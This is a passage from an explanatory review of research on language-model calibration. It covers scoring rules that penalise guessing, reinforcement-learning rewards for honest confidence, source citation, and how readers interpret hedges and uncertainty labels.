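Developers' documents contain little more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports for nine model families in 2026, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some. The review predates the Claude Fable models and GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't cover what their developers report. The researchers want developers to publish a calibration score next to every benchmark result. Once the methods are practical, they also want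 developers to report which training examples most influenced an answer, since only that would show what the confidence is based on.

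## Training models to say when they are guessing

Most tests give a blank the same score as a wrong answer, so a guess never lowers the expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so guessing could persist through post-training.

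Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The model's expected score for answering is positive only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than the confidence threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 90% chance scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average. Some exams for people also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

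Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They compared each model with a more cautious version of itself, which answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the cautious version made fewer errors but also got fewer questions right, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked it lower. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the cautious version scored higher at every penalty for wrong answers. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four ordinary models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

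### Objections to the penalty rule

The case study shows which version of a model the new scoring would favour, but not that the old scoring caused the guessing or that developers would change their training in response. Kalai and colleagues also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. These categories don't reflect how serious an error is, and the ideal penalty depends on what the user will do with the answer.

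A model may also abstain without following the threshold rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at three stages of post-training. At t = 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. One model treated up to 40% of questions inconsistently, for example by declining a question at a low threshold but answering it at a higher one.

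To check whether the models failed because they didn't know how likely their answers were to be right, Moon told them the probability and asked only whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Even a gradual response to the threshold could have scored about 0.22. So these models couldn't apply the rule even when they were told the probability. The four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, so this may be a weakness of small models.

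Training on the rule helped only partly. When Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow two thresholds, it didn't reliably follow others. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as t rose but still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. Alternatively, the model can always answer while separate software withholds answers whose estimated chance of being right is below t. Raising t then can't produce more answers, but the method needs good estimates. When the estimates were calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, this method did worse at t = 0.75 than adding the line about abstaining.

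Current factual tests use parts of the proposal. The AA-Omniscience index corresponds to t = 0.5, and Epoch AI's version of SimpleQA Verified corresponds to t = 0. The Epoch AI prompt also includes instructions for how to behave under the scoring, as Kalai and colleagues want. They argue that adding a few tests of uncertainty won't be enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

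### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, software scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring ones.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers is likely to make it overconfident. Suppose a model gives Florence a 60% probability and Rome 40%, and these probabilities match how often such answers are right. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, but if it always says Florence, it will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "Florence" towards 100%, although the answer is no more likely to be true.

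In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. During training, its average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Stated confidence also becomes less reliable, but mainly on tasks unlike those in training. The table shows three models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. The first two rows come from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), and the third from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

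| Model and training | Similar tasks: accuracy | Similar tasks: ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step factual questions | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 |

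The ECE fell on similar tasks only because the models became more accurate. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, the first row implies that average stated confidence rose from about 93% to about 100% on both kinds of task. That model's AUROC after training was 0.50, so its confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. Moon compared the open models before and after this training, which follows a stage of learning from example conversations. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 9 percentage points.

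### Learning from measured accuracy

The simplest way to teach a model to state its confidence is to measure how often it is right and train it to report that rate. Lin, Hilton and Evans did this in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), fine-tuning GPT-3 to state a confidence for a question and answer.

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, train a model to state its confidence based on how often it gives the same answer. They sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, group equivalent answers and record each group's share. They then fit a curve that converts each share to how often answers with that share are right. If answers with an 80% share are right only 55% of the time, the curve maps 80% to 55%. Finally, they fine-tune the model on its own answers, each followed by one of five phrases from "very low confidence" to "very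 high confidence". An answer mapped to 55% gets "medium confidence". The training set includes some wrong answers so that the model also learns when to use the lower phrases.

The table compares the trained models with versions of the same models that the researchers only prompted to state their confidence. MMLU is the exam described earlier, and SocialIQA is a set of questions about social situations.

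| Test and model | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Ministral 8B | 0.59 → 0.69 | 63.7% → 60.1% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 → 0.74 | 61.3% → 53.2% |
| SocialIQA, Ministral 8B | 0.54 → 0.63 | 72.1% → 71.2% |
| SocialIQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 68.5% → 65.3% |

In all four cases, the trained model's single answer had a higher AUROC than a method that draws 20 samples for every question. But accuracy fell each time, by as much as 8 points.

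### A preregistered failure

A similar experiment on Gemma 3 4B failed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* registered its method and criteria for success before collecting the evaluation data. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

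On new questions, AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan was to stop the study at that point.

The filter caused the failure by removing the questions the model usually got wrong. The model had answered 963 of the questions correctly all ten times and 729 incorrectly all ten times, with few in between. The filter left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%, so the model could learn to state high confidence without considering the question.

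In a follow-up outside the registered plan, training on all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.50, so the improvement came from the targets. Before training, a measure based on the model's token probabilities had scored 0.70.

The rescued model didn't learn graded confidence, though. It gave a confidence of 5% or 95% for almost every question. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, for an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%. It fell just as far with the filter, so the false answers in the second training set don't explain the loss. On MMLU, accuracy unexpectedly rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the control model gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause.

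### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning can train confidence directly if the reward favours honest probabilities. The Brier score does. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. Its penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Training can penalize a model by the squared difference between its stated confidence, q, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is smallest when q = p. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A rule that gives the lowest average penalty for stating the true probability is called a *proper scoring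 rule*. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not one, because the average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer. The expected reward is then

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

A model that honestly states its probability p of being right scores p² on average, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is false and stating 0% confidence in it. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty could also favor deliberately wrong answers, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

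Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then its confidence. Compared with training on correctness alone, ECE on similar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy barely changed (62.1% versus 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement that still left a large error. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

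The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they prompted the model trained on correctness alone to write an analysis, its ECE was still 0.34.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) score a right answer 2q − q² and a wrong one −q², where q is the model's stated confidence. This is RLCR's reward written in another form. On factual questions, their model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

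### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Other results suggest that RLCR can make a model less accurate. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got 32.8% right after RLCR and 40.0% after training on correctness alone. They attribute the difference to a conflict between RLCR's two goals. Making right answers more likely also tends to raise the model's confidence, which can interfere with correcting overconfidence.

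Their solution is to train the reasoning and the confidence separately. They reward the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, and reward only the tokens that state the confidence for calibration. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer was right with how often the model was right over several attempts at the same question. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the resulting model got 60.8% right with an ECE of 0.13, compared with 56.5% and 0.14 for RLCR.

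However, this method's confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones, and the model gets the highest average reward by always saying 85%. Using only the success rate would make the target 70%, but right and wrong answers to the same question would then have the same target.

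The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable and may also depend on details of the training. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics problems, it got 65.3% right after RLCR, 64.7% after the separated method and 64.2% after training on correctness alone.

### Confidence stuck at a few values

A reward can teach a model only about the confidence levels it tries. Wang and colleagues examined three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, before any training on confidence. Each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its replies, even though many of its answers were wrong.

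Reinforcement learning changes such a habit slowly. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a confidence level is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand replies and training samples eight replies per question, "30%" will appear in the samples for fewer than 1% of questions. Training will therefore rarely reinforce that level, even if it would earn the highest reward.

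During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model moved its confidence between a few high values until the average matched its accuracy, but it didn't learn which answers deserved less confidence. On a hard set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easy set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Across all the mathematics tests, though, it was better than the original model at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.72.

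Their remedy is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers have a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at each target level, which avoids the shortage of low targets that ruined the first Gemma experiment. The model learns the reasoning only from right answers, so it doesn't learn to imitate false ones.

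With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. Its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions, with no loss of accuracy. The supervised stage alone lowered AUROC on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also finds that models trained with RLCR or with Ma and colleagues' method give the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers. It proposes that the model produce its confidence through a calculation that training can adjust directly, rather than sampling it as text, so that learning doesn't depend on the model happening to try the right number. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written confidence but adds to the training signal the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

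### Marking doubt while the answer is still forming

When a model states its confidence at the end, it is too late to change the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. The reward depended on both the marker and the final answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No marker** | 5 | −2 |
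| **Marker** | 3.5 | 0 |

If the marker doesn't affect the answer, the average reward is 3.5p with it and 5p − 2(1 − p) without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when p is below about 57%. This threshold is much like Kalai and colleagues' t, although the prompt doesn't state it.

After training, the share of wrong answers with an uncertainty marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions, and accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Much of the accuracy gain may have come from formatting, because the original model completed the required answer line in only 59% of replies, while the trained model did so in almost all.

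The researchers combined the marker with a probe to decide when to search for documents. On a development set, the combination triggered a search for 88% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 15% for the original model. Of the answers that triggered a search, 83% were wrong. But the trained model answered about 71% of the questions in the six sets wrong, so if the development questions were about as hard, searching every time would have been nearly as precise. The marker's value depends on how many unnecessary searches it avoids, which the 88% figure doesn't measure.

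### Why calibration doesn't teach a model to report its grounds

None of these rewards depends on what an answer is based on. The formula for RLCR, p² − (q − p)², uses only the answer's chance of being right, p, and the stated confidence, q. A recalled fact, a derivation and a guess that each have a 70% chance of being right all earn 0.49 on average when the stated confidence is 70%. If the model also wrote "I remember this" or "I worked this out", the reward would be the same whether or not that was true.

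Such a reward can encourage a model to use grounding as a clue. But in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a model that goes by how easy each question looks can get the same Brier score as one that separates precedents from guesses. Training will favour whichever clue is easier to learn, which may well be familiarity. Refusal tuning, for instance, taught a model to decline questions about unfamiliar people but not to recognise its errors about familiar ones.

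*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) gives direct evidence that a model can learn to estimate its confidence well without examining its own basis for an answer. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned open models to predict whether an answer was right, and about 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the usual prompting and sampling methods. The models could also learn to predict whether other models' answers were right. They had no access to those models' internals, so these predictions must have relied on the question, the answer or the predicting model's own knowledge.

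Guo and colleagues call a wrong answer an "epistemic" error if the model's confidence in it is above 50%, and an "aleatoric" error otherwise. Training cut the share of errors that were epistemic from 92% to 35%. Because these labels depend only on confidence, the drop means the model became less confident when it was wrong, but not necessarily that it learned to distinguish missing knowledge from a question with no settled answer.

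### Training a model to cite its sources

To train a model to report whether its answers are grounded in its training data, developers need labels showing which answers are. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried one approach in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), giving every training document an identifier that the model could cite. The model first learns to associate each identifier with the facts in its document, then learns to answer questions and name a document that supports each answer. In experiments on synthetic data, the model could cite its sources without becoming much worse at predicting text, but rewriting the training documents in varied forms was important for this to work.

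*Cite Pretrain* (2025) extends the idea to a mixture of real and new documents. It restates each fact in several ways and trains the model to go both from source to fact and from fact to source. This worked better than just attaching an identifier to each document.

A citation gives the reader a document to check, which a confidence of 90% doesn't. But the model has to recall the identifier, so that can be a guess too. The model would also need examples in which the right response is that it has no source. Otherwise it would learn to cite a document for everything, just as the first Gemma model learned to say 95% for everything.

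Developers could apply the penalty rule to the citation instead of the answer. Suppose a citation earns 1 point if the document supports the answer and loses 3 if it doesn't, while "no source" scores 0. The model should then cite a document only if it is more than 75% sure that the document supports the answer. A false answer copied from a false document would still earn the full point, which is right for a test of grounding. A separate score could measure whether the answer is true.

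This would work best for precedent-based answers. A derived answer may have no single document to name, so "I worked this out" would be the honest report. When a fact appears in thousands of documents, the model could cite any of them, but the one it names may have had no particular influence on its answer.

### Replacing memory with a document

Retrieval avoids some of these problems by searching for documents and adding them to the prompt. The support for the answer is then in text that both the model and the reader can consult, unlike the training set. The model can still misread a document or ignore it and answer from memory. Kalai and colleagues also point out that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards guessing, and that search doesn't help with errors such as miscounting letters.

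*CalibraRL* (2026) addresses the first of these problems by training a model to answer from the documents it receives or say "I don't know". The training is meant to discourage both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions. But the labels are still based on whether the answer is correct, so the model could earn the same credit for a right answer from memory as for one the documents support.

Retrieval makes it much easier to label how much support a prompt gives for an answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA questions that each need two paragraphs to answer. They removed neither, one or both paragraphs in equal proportions, so they knew how much support each prompt contained. But they rewarded only correctness and calibration, and their main results combine all three cases, so the low ECE doesn't show whether the model noticed the missing paragraphs. Training on the same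 data could also teach a model to state separately whether the prompt contains the necessary evidence. A model that answered correctly from memory would then be rewarded for the answer, but would still have to say that the paragraphs didn't support it.

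## Wording the difference for a reader

A model with usable estimates of how likely its answer is to be right, and of how much evidence supports it, still has to put them into words. Suppose a user asks what year Ingrid Solberg, an imaginary painter, was born. The model has no record of her birth date, but it has the dates of some of her paintings. From these it estimates a 40% chance that she was born in 1874 and an 85% chance that she was born in the 1870s.

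| Form | Reply | What the reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "1874, with 40% confidence" | Whether the model remembers the date or estimated it |
| Probability word | "Possibly 1874" | The same, and what chance "possibly" stands for |
| Source phrase | "I'm guessing 1874 from the dates of her paintings" | How likely 1874 is |
| Less specific answer | "In the 1870s" | How sure the model is, and on what basis |
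| Abstention | "I don't know" | That the 1870s are a good bet |

The percentage helps a reader decide whether the risk of a mistake is acceptable, and the source phrase helps them check the answer. A reader would naturally look for a biography after "I recall 1874", but ask whether the analogy holds after "by analogy with other painters of her school", even if both replies have the same 40% chance of being right. A reply can also give both the likelihood and the source: "Probably in the 1870s. I don't remember a date, so I'm estimating from when she painted."

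A model can hedge by giving a less specific answer, which still commits it to a claim. Under Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule with a threshold of 75%, answering "1874" would score −1.4 on average and "the 1870s" would score 0.4. But "after 1500", which is nearly certain to be right but useless, would score almost a full point, so a grader would have to give narrower answers more credit. Climate scientists face the same trade-off. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors at the UN's climate science panel to make findings general enough to fit the evidence but not so general that they lose their meaning.

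### Evidential markers

Linguists call expressions such as "I saw", "I heard" and "according to Wikipedia" *evidential markers*, because they state where the speaker's information came from. English speakers can leave them out, but Turkish marks the source in the past tense. *Geldi* ("came") normally describes an arrival the speaker witnessed, and *gelmiş* one the speaker inferred or heard about. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) argues that many reliability problems in language models are also about the source of information. A model's claim may rest on the prompt, a retrieved document, its memory, an inference or nothing at all, and the wording usually doesn't show which.

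Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tested how such phrases in a prompt affect a model's answers. They added one of 50 phrases to each trivia question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and let the model finish the sentence. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3's accuracy averaged 47% with phrases expressing doubt and 40% with phrases expressing certainty. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% with "I'm certain it's" and 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Evidential markers, which indicate the source of a claim, raised accuracy on three of the four sets. With "Online says it's", accuracy on TriviaQA was 66%, compared with 63% for the plain question.

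The training text probably explains this. In posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, Zhou and colleagues found expressions such as "I'm sure" 280 times per million words in questions but 104 times in answers. Expressions such as "it could be" were about twice as common in answers as in questions. A confident phrase may therefore have made the prompt look as if it was written by someone who didn't know the answer.

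The phrases seem to have worked as cues to a type of text, with little connection to evidence. "Online says" helped even though nobody had looked anything up. The danger is that a model may also write such a phrase without checking a source, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a false attribution can be highly believable.

The effect of certainty was smaller in GPT-4, which got 82% on TriviaQA with hedges and 79% with emphatic phrases, compared with 47% and 39% for GPT-3. More recent studies test how far models believe statements in a prompt. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 forms. Appeals to authority ("According to the World Factbook") were among the more persuasive forms and reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes") among the less persuasive,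 which is sensible. But the models were also persuaded by a formal tone and by the tone people use with small children, neither of which is evidence that a statement is true.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model gave the probability of a hypothesis before and after reading a new sentence, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the models moved less in the right direction after hearsay, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Some discount is reasonable, though the data don't show how large it should be. But in several set-ups, hearsay also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which caution alone wouldn't explain. Jhang also describes an experiment with Turkish verb endings in which a source's credibility affected people consistently but affected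 models inconsistently, often in the opposite direction.

### Two scales for human experts

US intelligence analysts and writers of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports have to state likelihood separately from the quality of their evidence. The analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Both the directive and the IPCC's guidance give seven bands of likelihood.

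| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC climate report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% chance counts as both "likely" and "very likely". A model that used these words would have to specify which scale it was using.

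In both systems, "confidence" means something different from likelihood. For an intelligence analyst, it describes the basis for a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that readers shouldn't interpret this confidence as a probability. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, so an IPCC author could use the phrase for the fair coin, but for the obscure birthplace would report limited evidence and give no likelihood.

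Researchers at National Intelligence University concluded, in a critique ODNI released in 2024, that the intelligence system has worked poorly. Agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence, but separating them in 2015 didn't end the confusion. One analyst suggested that the intelligence community was trying to express "on one scale concepts that require at least two scales". The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried two scales in 1976, with percentages for the judgment and letters for the sources, but later dropped them.

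The critique also argues that the two ratings can't vary independently, since it would be nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then report low confidence in that judgment. The objection is sound for a forecast like that, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. But a model that has no information about a person can still correctly give a 99.7% probability that they weren't born on 3 July, because there are 365 days in a year. A rating of the evidence therefore has to make clear whether it covers general background or only information about the case.

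Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers of climate reports may interpret a likelihood word differently when the possible consequences are severe. O'Reilly observes in *Uncertainty* that the stylised language makes the reports harder to read.

To use such a scheme honestly, a model would need a calibrated probability, a separate measure of its evidence, and a description of the evidence behind the rating, which the IPCC calls a traceable account. When the evidence is a set of retrieved documents, the model can count them, check whether they agree and cite them. When it answers from memory, it can rely on little more than familiarity, so the honest rating for many of these answers would be "evidence not assessed".

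### Labels for training density

The engineer who tested repeated answers about sports leagues had earlier proposed that a model supply such a rating with every answer. The idea came from aerospace, where engineers record the range of conditions in which tests have confirmed a model. Each answer would have a label for how densely the training data covers its topic:

- High density: 95% confidence
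- Moderate density: 66%
- Low density: 33%

Two more labels would show whether the specific problem lies within and near the training data, and how stable the answer is when the question changes slightly. The overall confidence would be the product of the three. For the minimum wire gauge for a 20-amp circuit, all three are 95%, which gives 86%. For a diagnosis of Lyme disease from a list of symptoms, they are 95%, 25% and 50%, which gives 12%. The diagnosis needs more than one label because the training data contains a great deal about Lyme disease but nothing about this patient.

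The engineer chose the percentages only as illustrations, but a larger problem is that density doesn't measure accuracy. The outdated answer about Messi's club, for example, would get a high-density label. Multiplying the labels also assumes they are independent, as the engineer acknowledged. A well-covered topic usually has nearby examples and stable answers too, so the product may count one weakness three times. With these figures, even a perfectly documented fact can't score above 86%.

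The other obstacle is that training data is private, so outsiders couldn't check a developer's labels. The engineer also suspected that vendors would rather not reveal where their models are weak. A label would be easier to defend if it dropped the percentage and described only the support for the answer, for example "many training documents give this date". Like the IPCC's "robust evidence", it would then describe only the evidence, and a separate number would give the chance that the answer is right.

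### How people and models read uncertainty words

To measure how much such words convey, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people sentences containing 14 different expressions, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". They asked how likely the speaker thought the event was, in steps of 5%. On average, two people's figures for the same expression matched exactly only about 18% of the time. Someone who always gave the most popular figure for each expression would have matched other people's figures 28% of the time.

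Seven of the ten models in the study came closer to the typical reading than the average person did. Gemini matched it 25% of the time and GPT-4 24%. But when the sentence was about a fact the models could judge for themselves, such as the capital of Peru, their score fell by 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 for people. The figures they gave also shifted depending on whether the statement was true, so in effect they mixed their own beliefs with the speaker's.

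This could distort a summary. Belem and colleagues had ChatGPT write headlines for two passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". When the conclusion was that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the conclusion was that vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. Neither headline preserves the level of certainty the scientists expressed, though the second may be better journalism.

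Models are less dependable when they choose the words themselves. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the accuracy of answers containing a given marker shifted significantly with the type of question. A reader who learned what a model's "probably" meant on trivia couldn't rely on that meaning elsewhere. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compared markers with the models' internal confidence. The models ranked the markers in partly the same order across tasks but struggled to use different markers for distinct levels of confidence. Larger models were more consistent but no better at separating the levels.

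### Whether hedges change what readers do

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons plus a worded hint, or nothing. The researchers set any sign of confidence to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

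People rated the accuracy of answers labeled with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labeled with low confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The arbitrary confidence label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and neither had much effect. Evidence given in words, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", had no clearly different effect from a plain label. After the researchers revealed the right answer, the format no longer mattered, though trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence.

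The labels carried no information, so the experiment couldn't test whether accurate ones would improve judgments. It also measured impressions without requiring anyone to act on the answer. Interviews with eight users suggest why a bare number has so little effect. Some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, a belief that gives a person less reason to check it.

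In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured how displays of uncertainty affect people's decisions. They had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on four of them. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each step of the argument, others saw doubtful words highlighted, and others saw no uncertainty information. Highlighting made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made people search the web and open links less often. Both kinds of score lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

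None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers think the questions may have been too hard. The scores may also have contributed, because the researchers deliberately used typical ones, which often show high confidence when the model is wrong. The drop in checking is still a concern, because a detailed display of doubt can give readers the impression that the answer has already been checked, and they may then not check it themselves.

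Small differences in phrasing can also affect how much people rely on a model's answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but…" worked less well. The model's certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system was certain and 5.6 when it wasn't.

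None of these experiments made the most relevant comparison, which would show readers answers worded as "I recall", "I worked this out" and "I'm guessing", all equally likely to be right, and measure which ones the readers checked.

### The cost of constant hedging

Hedges help a reader only if some answers don't have them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges every one. A cautious reader has to check all 100 to find the 20 errors. If the model hedges only 30 answers, and those include 15 of the errors, the reader can find three quarters of the errors with 30 checks. Checking all 100 would catch every error, but few readers will keep checking when every answer is hedged.

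Hedges can also lead people to doubt correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

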